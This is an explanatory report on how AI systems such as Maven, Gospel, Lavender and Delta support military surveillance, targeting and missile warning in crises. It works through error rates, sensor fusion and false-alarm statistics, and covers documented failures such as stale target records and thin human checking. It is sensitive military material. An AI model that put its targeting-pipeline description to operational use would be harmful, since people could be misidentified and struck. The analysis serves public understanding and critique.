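# AI Surveillance and Prediction in Military Crisis Decisions

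## Who decides in a military crisis, and what AI contributes

A military crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a high risk of war and believe they have little time to act. The presidents, ministers and commanders who make the main decisions rarely look at the raw evidence. They work from reports that have passed through a chain of sensors, software, analysts and briefers, any of which can omit or overstate something. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) along most of that chain to choose where to point satellites, identify objects in the images, merge many sources into one picture, estimate what an opponent will do and suggest responses.

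Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments, forecasts or options to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military and civilian use of such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees, branching sets of rules that people wrote by hand. Developers now mostly use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from large numbers of examples.

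*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found no single clean definition of AI decision support in the literature and instead described it by six functions: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, sharing information, connecting to other military systems, and automating the steps that follow a decision. The last function goes somewhat beyond "support". For example, the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining intelligence, choosing targets and planning strikes, sends target details and firing orders to artillery units once a human approves.

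### From a satellite image to an order

In a hypothetical crisis, two states have traded threats for a week. One photographs the other's missile base from orbit, and the image shows fourteen heavy vehicles outside the garages where they are normally kept.

Somebody chose to take that picture. Satellites cannot look everywhere, so a collection manager decides which places they photograph and when. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, wants software to help with this too: NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that continuously offers collection managers options, given the limits of the satellites, standing needs and new events. (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, information drawn from imagery and location data.)

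When the image reaches the ground, a computer-vision program marks the vehicles and sends an alert. An imagery analyst checks whether they are missile launchers or something else, such as fuel trucks. A watch officer then decides whether to wake anyone. At the US agency, that officer has a good deal of freedom. In public remarks published by NGA, its director described a night watch that evaluates new imagery and gives commanders and officials verbal notice "within seconds or minutes", without prompting from the agency's leaders.

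An analyst who works with all kinds of sources then compares the image with radio intercepts, diplomatic reporting and the other state's usual exercise calendar, and judges what the movement probably means. A briefer condenses that judgement into a page, or two minutes of speech, for busy policymakers. This step can fail even when all the earlier ones have gone well. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes the intelligence scholar Cynthia Grabo's axiom that a warning does not exist until someone has conveyed it to the policymaker and the policymaker knows that it was a warning.

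Who decides depends on the size of the response. In the United States, a combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of forces in one region, can put units on higher alert or move aircraft. The decision to attack another state's missile base would normally go up to the secretary of defense and the president. Staff officers turn the decision into orders for particular units. Orders to nuclear forces travel over the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which also carry warnings to leaders.

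Decision time is the time left for judgement after sensing, confirmation and briefing, and before leaders must give an order if it is to take effect. Suppose the launchers could fire six hours after leaving their garages. The image arrives after 50 minutes, the analysts need 40 minutes, a second satellite pass to confirm the finding takes two hours, and the briefing takes 30 minutes, for a total of four hours. If the protective measure under discussion, such as flying bombers away from their bases, takes an hour to carry out, the leader has one hour to think. Software that cut the analysts' work from 40 minutes to one would give the leader 39 more minutes, provided that no other step used them up.

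Military writers usually describe the whole sequence as the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Observing is photographing the base and spotting the vehicles, and orienting is working out what they are doing there. In Wood and colleagues' mapping, decision-support systems serve these two phases by sorting raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and the "decide" phase by generating and ranking courses of action. The sequence is a loop because acting changes what both sides see next. For example, bombers that take off for safety will show up on the other state's radar. Boyd's model came out of combat, where the quicker side usually gains an advantage. It is much less obvious that speed also helps in a crisis that both sides would prefer to end without a war.

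### Four kinds of work, and the models that do them

Wood and colleagues argue against discussing military "AI" as one thing, because a fair criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. It helps to separate four tasks that AI can perform as information passes from the missile base to the leader: recognising, combining, forecasting and proposing.

Image models recognise objects. Developers show a model many thousands of pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects, and adjust it until its labels match theirs. When given a new picture, the model draws a box around each vehicle and attaches a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.93". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2024), then NGA's director, said that computer vision "does detections and then sometimes renders automatic findings and text". A related technique detects anomalies by building a baseline of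 normal activity at a site, which analysts call its pattern of life. The software raises an alert when activity departs from that baseline, for example when there are fourteen vehicles outside a site that usually has zero to three.

A reader may take a score of 0.93 to mean a 93 per cent chance that the object is a launcher, but that is true only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The reader also cannot assume that an analyst, like the one in the imagined story, has checked the picture. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth told a conference that the agency labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" and that "no human hands" take part in disseminating them.

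Combining sources, or data fusion, usually takes several models at once. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image models process the pictures, and language-processing models process the text. According to Palantir, users can also write their own rules for automatic alerts. An officer might ask for an alert whenever launchers leave their garages and the base's radio traffic stops in the same hour. The output is typically a map on which one symbol stands for many pieces of evidence. This is convenient, but it can hide that two pieces came from the same original source and so do not confirm each other.

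Forecasting needs a statistical model that relates past indicators to past outcomes. The model gives the probability of an event within a set period, such as "12 per cent chance of a launch within 72 hours". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The laws of motion largely determine where a missile will land once its engine has burned out, but no comparable law covers a general's decision to fire it, and wars are rare enough that a model has few past cases to learn from. The researchers count "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that no system can answer with certainty.

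Developers have turned to large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible new text, to propose options. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental model that generates courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. In the imagined crisis, it might produce a ranked list of options, such as dispersing the bombers, raising the alert level and striking the launchers, with a paragraph of reasons for each. Language models can also write the briefing itself. CSET's researchers warn that such models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. Fluent writing also makes it harder for a reader to tell which statements are based on a photograph and which are guesses.

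### What a detection leaves open

Fourteen missile launchers outside their garages could mean an exercise, preparation for an attack, or a frightened government scattering its missiles so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. A sharper image would look the same in all three cases, so analysts need other kinds of evidence, such as what happened the last ten times the launchers came out or what the base's commander has told subordinates. Of the four kinds of work, AI is most reliable at recognition, but identifying launchers is easier than working out why they moved.

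Intelligence services distinguish two kinds of warning, and the missile base could produce either. Strategic warning is notice, usually days or weeks ahead, that an attack is being prepared. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, for example when a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch. The vehicles outside the garages could at most support a strategic warning, since nobody has fired anything. Proctor traces this division to the Cold War practice of having intelligence agencies handle strategic warning and military operators handle tactical warning. Some writers now reserve "strategic" for threats six months to two years away and call anything within days or weeks "tactical", while others classify a warning by the seniority of the person who receives it.

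These categories do not fit a fast-moving crisis well. In later work, Proctor (2024) adds "dynamic warning", which informs decisions about positioning forces during a crisis, and treats delivering a warning persuasively to people with authority to act as a separate function. Timing matters for all of them. John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning, said in an interview that Proctor cites, "Warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." But leaders who hear many early warnings that come to nothing stop listening.

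A false alarm is a warning of an attack or threat that does not exist. How likely one is depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs, leaving aside any new evidence. If the launchers have left their garages forty times in ten years, always for an exercise, the forty-first time is probably an exercise too. But if it follows a week of threats, it differs from the other forty, and somebody has to judge how much weight the threats deserve, because the count of past exercises cannot settle that.

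### Advice, weapons and the meaning of approval

A decision-support system, such as software that puts the fourteen launchers on a target list and leaves the attack to someone else, is neither an autonomous nor a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definitions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the academic terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons, respectively.

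AI decision-support software escapes much of the regulation that covers autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's main policy on those weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, regard this as a serious gap because the exempt software now shapes lethal decisions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive. A Senate bill from the same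 period would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like.

Officials often answer such worries by pointing to the person who approves the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This can be true even when the human exercises little judgment. At three in the morning, a commander might look at a ranked list of three options and approve the top one after forty seconds. The log would record a name, a time and a decision, just as it would if the commander had spent twenty minutes on the images, asked about the exercise calendar and sent back two earlier lists.

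Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". If the software doesn't list calling the other government as an option, the commander may not think of it. Wood and colleagues raise framing effects, the well-known finding that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

Human staff officers, too, have always chosen which options reach their commander and in what order. But a commander can question the officer who drew up the list and probably knows that officer's record. By contrast, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under time pressure struggle to verify machine recommendations independently. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it shrinks when the person has time and access to the underlying evidence.

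Two biases affect how reliable the approval is. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a watch officer ignores the missile base because no alert has come. In an error of commission, the officer passes on an alert about launchers that are really fuel trucks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative, and it can also be deadly. According to the paper, the combat system of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Telling officers simply to distrust automated advice would therefore be a mistake.

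### Two expectations

Supporters of these systems expect better information to calm crises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that AI can find patterns people miss and does not tire. They imagine systems that, among other things, alert a combatant commander to unusual adversary behaviour, assess the risk and suggest ways to reduce it. For example, if software can show that an adversary's launchers come out every spring and go back within two days, the commander has a reason to leave bombers where they are.

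Critics expect the reverse. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, calls it a paradox that states adopt AI to reduce uncertainty on the battlefield and thereby introduce new sources of unpredictability, including vulnerable data and brittle algorithms. Critics also worry about speed. Leaders who get an assessment in seconds may feel they must respond within minutes, and hurried responses can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict or in the threats made.

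Both expectations could be right about different systems, or about one system on different days. The outcome depends largely on whether AI reduces the uncertainty that frightens leaders, which is usually more about what the launchers are for than where they are. It also depends on who gets the time that faster analysis saves. With 39 extra minutes, the commander in the imagined crisis could wait for another satellite pass or send the bombers up that much earlier.

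## How AI directs surveillance and turns sensor data into targets

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from first sighting to strike. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* lists its stages as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing means establishing an object's exact position and confirming what it is. In a crisis, the stages before "engage" run even though nobody has yet given an order to fire. By the time a leader asks what could be done about the fourteen launchers in the imagined missile base, software may already have mapped them, ranked them as targets and proposed aircraft that could reach them.

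| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor tasking | Orbits, weather, standing requests, earlier sightings | A schedule of where satellites and drones look next | Closely watched places seem busier than neglected ones |
| Object detection | Images, video, radar returns | Boxes with labels and scores | A launcher label on a fuel truck, or no label on a hidden launcher |
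| Track matching | Positions and times from several sensors | One track for each object | Two vehicles become one track, or one vehicle becomes two |
| Shared picture | Tracks, reports, databases, positions of friendly forces | One map for all users | An old or doubtful entry looks the same as a fresh one |
| Target ranking | Candidate targets, the commander's priorities, lists of protected sites | An ordered target list | A wrongly identified object gets a high rank |
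| Weapon pairing | The list, plus the location, fuel and arms of friendly units | A proposed unit, weapon and route | The plan relies on outdated stock figures |
| Damage assessment | Images and reports from after the strike | A damage estimate and a new target list | A collapsed roof passes for a destroyed target |

### Choosing where to look

Collection managers always have more requests than sensors. Scheduling software assigns a value to each possible observation and chooses the set with the highest total value that orbits, fuel and weather allow. An obvious way to set these values is to look at where sensors have found things before.

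That guide can mislead badly. Suppose two depots are equally active, and each satellite pass over either one spots vehicles with probability 0.3. Ten passes a day over the first depot produce three sightings on average, while one pass over the second produces 0.3. Software that ranks by raw count rates the first depot as ten times as busy and gives it the next spare pass, which raises its count further. A worse rule shares out passes in proportion to the previous day's sightings. The single pass over the second depot has a 0.7 chance of finding nothing, and the rule then gives that depot no passes. Without passes there are no new sightings of the depot's vehicles, so the mistake is never corrected.

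Dividing sightings by passes corrects for this. The first depot has three sightings a day from ten passes, and the second averages 0.3 from one, so both have a rate of 0.3 sightings per pass. But the first depot's rate is more reliable because it is based on more passes. After ten days the software has 100 passes over the first depot and 10 over the second. The standard error of each rate, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) for n passes, or about 0.05 for the first depot and 0.14 for the second. A sensible scheduler therefore reserves some passes for places it has little data on. It also excludes from the count any passes on which the sensor could not have detected anything, such as those over thick cloud.

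The same error can appear over time at one site. Suppose tension rises and collection managers increase coverage of a missile base from one pass a day to ten. Average daily sightings climb from 0.3 to 3, although the garrison's activity hasn't changed. A chart of raw sightings would show a tenfold increase in the same week that leaders fear an attack.

### Detecting objects and matching tracks

The Maven Smart System marks its detections with yellow boxes on live satellite or drone video, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Analysts then confirm or reject the labels. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery by eye. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images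 now get them in minutes with detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

In tests that became public in 2024, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures are now old, and they don't account for volume, since human analysts leave some images unopened.

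Fusion software then has to match detections from different sensors. Suppose a radar picks up a moving object and a drone films a truck nearby two minutes later. The software projects the radar track forward to the time of the video, measures the gap between the projected and filmed positions, and compares it with the combined uncertainty of the two sensors. If the radar is accurate to 100 metres and the drone to 20, the combined uncertainty is √(100² + 20²), or about 102 metres. A gap of 150 metres is about one and a half times that, so the software would normally treat the two detections as one vehicle. If the gap were 400 metres, it would probably start a new track.

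Convoys are harder to track. When trucks are 50 metres apart, several ways of pairing new detections with known vehicles fit about equally well, and the program may swap two vehicles' identities. Gaps in coverage also make tracking harder, since a truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within nine kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes out of sight.

Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose analysts put the odds that a site is hiding launchers at 1 to 4. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if launchers are there as if they are not, which makes the odds even, a probability of 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to 80 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first by way of another agency, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Software can tell these cases apart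 only if each report carries a record of its origin, which is easily lost when one organisation summarises another's work.

### From the shared map to the strike

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by CSIS. The gain for analysts seems large. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a wrong symbol on a shared map reaches everyone who uses it, and separate systems at least gave people occasional chances to notice that two records disagreed.

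The next step is to rank the possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes lists by category, such as radar stations, missile batteries and senior commanders, in order of strategic importance. Ranking by importance does not account for confidence in the identification, so a building thought to be a regional headquarters can top the list even if the only evidence for that is six years old. "No strike" lists of protected sites, such as schools, should prevent some mistakes. However, in the process that Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes, the intelligence directorate that builds the target database also compiles the "no strike" lists, so one missed change on the ground can affect both.

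Maven also proposes how to carry out a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and compares available aircraft or other strike units by distance, fuel and time to strike. A weapons specialist and a lawyer advise before the orders go out. A thousand individually well-chosen strikes may still not make a good overall plan, and Stanley said the Iran war showed the need to plan using a 90-day view of munitions stocks.

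According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. A target wrongly judged to have survived goes back on the list, while one wrongly judged destroyed leads commanders to underestimate the enemy. The review does not establish whether the building was the right one to hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what made the decision.

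In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described such systems as algorithms "chained together", with the flaws of each feeding into the next. A chain of six steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, would be right about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶) if errors were independent and nobody caught any. Human reviewers should raise that figure if they check the evidence behind a mistake and not just the output it led to.

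### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 because US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Its algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and a US base in Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book about the programme. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

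Object detection software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. In an early case, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died. The survivor, who lost an arm, told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

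The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, then worked with software companies to develop the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

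Maven gained a language model in late 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic brought Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Accounts of Claude's role differ. A source told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Defense One calls it an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other models and did not recommend targets directly. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an officer who asks a language model to list missile batteries by importance gets a target list even if older software found the batteries.

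The Pentagon then changed AI suppliers during a war. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in early 2026 the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the new model suppliers and said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

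That assurance is difficult to check from outside. Two models can summarise the same reports differently, and officers who are used to one model have to learn how another behaves. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon went from one approved vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in staff and facilities for evaluating the models.

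### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the best-known figure for Maven's efficiency. It concludes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched a development exercise.

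The comparison measures how many people a targeting cell needs for a similar level of performance. It comes from exercises in which units fired at practice targets, and it does not measure how often the cell would misidentify something when a real enemy was hiding and shooting back. The figure of 20 people also excludes those elsewhere who write the software and maintain the databases.

Some later accounts, including Tech Brew's, applied the figure to the Iran war. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said Maven cut the staff needed to plan something as big as the Iraq war by nine-tenths, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. On ordinary working hours, that would cut 4,000 hours of labour to four. These savings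 of tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold refer to different jobs, and none of them is evidence about accuracy.

### The scale of the campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign that began on 28 February 2026, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

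US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, which fits the pace of 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports after three weeks. According to Manson's book, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the programme has sped up targeting to as many as 5,000 targets in a single day. If so, the software could supply targets more than ten times as fast as US forces struck them, and the pace of strikes would have been limited by aircraft, munitions and human review.

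Reports also use "targets" and "strikes" interchangeably, although one target can be struck more than once. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in the first days of the war (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The evidence also does not show that Maven discovered the 13,000 targets. The United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Planners added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the attack. According to the same story, Maven suggested targets during the planning, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The White House's count, as Klare reports it, sorts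 targets by type, with more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial ones, but does not show who or what first proposed them.

Most targets on the first day were probably prepared in advance, since headquarters and fixed radars can be located beforehand. A mobile launcher that leaves a tunnel in the fourth week has to be found with current sensor data. For a headquarters, the software may have done little more than rank an existing file and pair the target with a missile. Maven could therefore have "helped strike" 1,000 targets in a day even if Sankar is right that AI does not pick the targets.

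By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A leader deciding whether to attack in a crisis could make the same mistake, because a long, ranked target list gives little idea of how the war would end.

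### Israeli and Ukrainian systems

Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Tech Brew repeats a former Israeli chief of staff's claim that one AI system, usually taken to be the Gospel, generated about 100 targets a day, when the army had previously produced about 50 a year. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers often adopted Lavender's output with little checking, although they knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

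The Israeli army disputed this. It said the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants the army could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Soufan Center (2026), a US security research group, sides with the critics, citing reports of minimal checks before strikes. The army's description cannot settle the dispute, because officers can use a database as a target list. Records of what the officers checked would be much better evidence. Membership of an armed group is also harder to verify than the presence of a truck, because no photograph shows it directly.

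Ukraine's Delta is closer to Maven's shared map. It combines drone video, satellite images, other sensor data and soldiers' reports, and front-line units use it to track Russian forces. Drones watch much of the front almost constantly, so many entries are only minutes old. Outdated records are therefore probably a smaller problem for Delta than for a long-prepared campaign against a distant country, but jamming and decoys are likely to be bigger problems.

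### Stale records, unfamiliar conditions and decoys

Even a small rate of change makes a long target list unreliable if nobody updates it. If 1 per cent of the sites change use each year, about 96 out of 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. Better image recognition will not help if nobody orders a new image, or if the software only confirms that a building still stands at the coordinates. An outdated record appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have had an updated review.

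Detection models can also be less accurate in conditions that their training images didn't cover. Maven's early training images were mostly of deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain. Probasco found that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Unlike people on an exercise range, analysts watching a foreign missile base in its first snowfall of the year don't know what is really there, so they could miss a similar decline. The score next to each yellow box will not necessarily drop when the model's accuracy does.

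A decoy, such as a dummy missile launcher, only has to resemble the real thing in the kinds of data the other side collects. A dummy that looks convincing in a photograph may therefore be exposed by a second type of sensor, such as one that measures heat, though the side using decoys can respond by building better ones. A site full of decoys can also attract sensor passes that would have been more useful elsewhere. A government that fears a first strike has good reason to put out decoys purely to protect its real missiles, but the other side's software may then report twice as many launchers in the open as the week before.

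## Missile warning, detection thresholds and false alarms

If one of the launchers in the imagined crisis fired a missile, an infrared satellite would detect the heat of its motor almost at once. The officers on duty would then have to establish whether the signal was real, what had produced it and where the missile was going. The United States has used computers for much of this work since the 1960s. It has declassified a good deal about their errors, which gives missile warning a longer public record of mistakes than most other kinds of automated military warning.

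### Detection, discrimination and notification

In 2011, US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, issued SI 534-16, an instruction that is probably the most detailed public guide to US missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under freedom of information law. Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction, but Hayes considers its main design still relevant.

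The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background such as the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres by data link or voice. Each can fail separately. Mistaking sunlight for a rocket flame is a detection error, and mistaking a research rocket for a warhead is a discrimination error. In June 1980 a notification error changed a correct report of no missiles into a report of two as it left the computer. According to the instruction, the rate of false reports can be adjusted in all three roles, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

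The instruction defines "strategic warning" as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which can arrive minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand. Hayes points out that this definition combines what analysts usually separate into strategic and tactical warning. In practice, the instruction distinguishes warning for national leaders from warning for forces in one region, or theatre.

Strategic and theatre missile warning have very different standards. Strategic warning must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", because presidents would use it in decisions about nuclear weapons. Theatre missiles have short flight times, so regional commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which favours the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts a greater likelihood of false reports. Hayes doubts that the strategic standard is realistic, and calls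 the assumption of unambiguous information "often misleading if not delusional".

### Missed attacks against false alarms

Suppose warning software scores every flash of heat by how closely it resembles a rocket launch. Harmless flashes score 0 on average and real launches score 5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The software raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

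| Threshold | False alarms per million harmless flashes | Missed launches per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 23 |
| 4 | 32 | 159 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 catches another 136 launches in every thousand, but it produces more than forty times as many false alarms. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Better sensors or software can reduce both by moving the two averages further apart. If real launches scored 7 on average, a threshold of 4 would miss only about one in a thousand, and false alarms would stay at 32 per million. Much of the technical case for AI in missile warning is that it could separate the averages in this way.

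US satellites had the same trade-off during the Cold War. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how they compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. The two senators called it "a continuing problem" to keep the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overloading it with irrelevant data. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. None led to the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

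The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A false theatre warning may send soldiers into shelters for a few minutes, while a missed missile may kill them. The instruction accordingly classes an operator's failure to release a report of a real missile at a theatre warning site as a "mission failure". If the operator releases a false report, the site cancels it by data message and voice.

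In peacetime, an operator at a theatre site must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This rule is separate from the requirement for two people to handle nuclear weapons. It guards against accidental presses, but not against errors of judgment, because an officer who has misread a heat source will still press the button twice. Relaxing the rule probably adds few false reports, but they would arrive when their readers were most inclined to believe them.

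The same infrared satellites and control station supply both the theatre and strategic warning networks, so a fault in the satellites or the station could produce false reports in both networks.

### How likely an attack is after an alarm

An alarm from a very accurate sensor can still be almost certainly false. Bayes' rule shows why. Let *p* be the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm. Let *d* be the probability that the sensor raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* the probability that it does so if there is none. The probability of an attack, given an alarm, is then:

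*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

In an invented example, the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10 million each time the system checks for missiles, the detection probability is 0.99 and the false-alarm probability is 1 in 100,000. Out of a billion checks, about 100 would coincide with an attack, and the sensor would detect about 99 of these. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 10,100 alarms would be real, so an alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

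These assumptions are not especially optimistic. With a check every ten minutes, they imply a false alarm about every two years and a nuclear attack about every 190 years. The alarm increases the probability of attack nearly a hundred-thousandfold, but the probability remains low because it was so low to begin with.

A second sensor with the same detection probability and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 would, if it worked independently of the first, confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only ten of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 91 per cent.

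The benefit of a second sensor depends mostly on its errors being independent of the first one's. Suppose it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, perhaps because the same glare affects both. It then confirms about 5,000 false alarms along with the 98 real attacks, so the probability that a confirmed alarm is real is only about 2 per cent. The officer on duty would see two alarms whether or not the errors were independent.

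The practical answer to this problem is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensors that rely on different physical effects. In the US system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars later detect the missile itself by reflected radio waves. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it should not produce a radar track. The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites observe a launch from different angles. This helps locate the missile, but two infrared satellites share more weaknesses than a satellite and a radar do.

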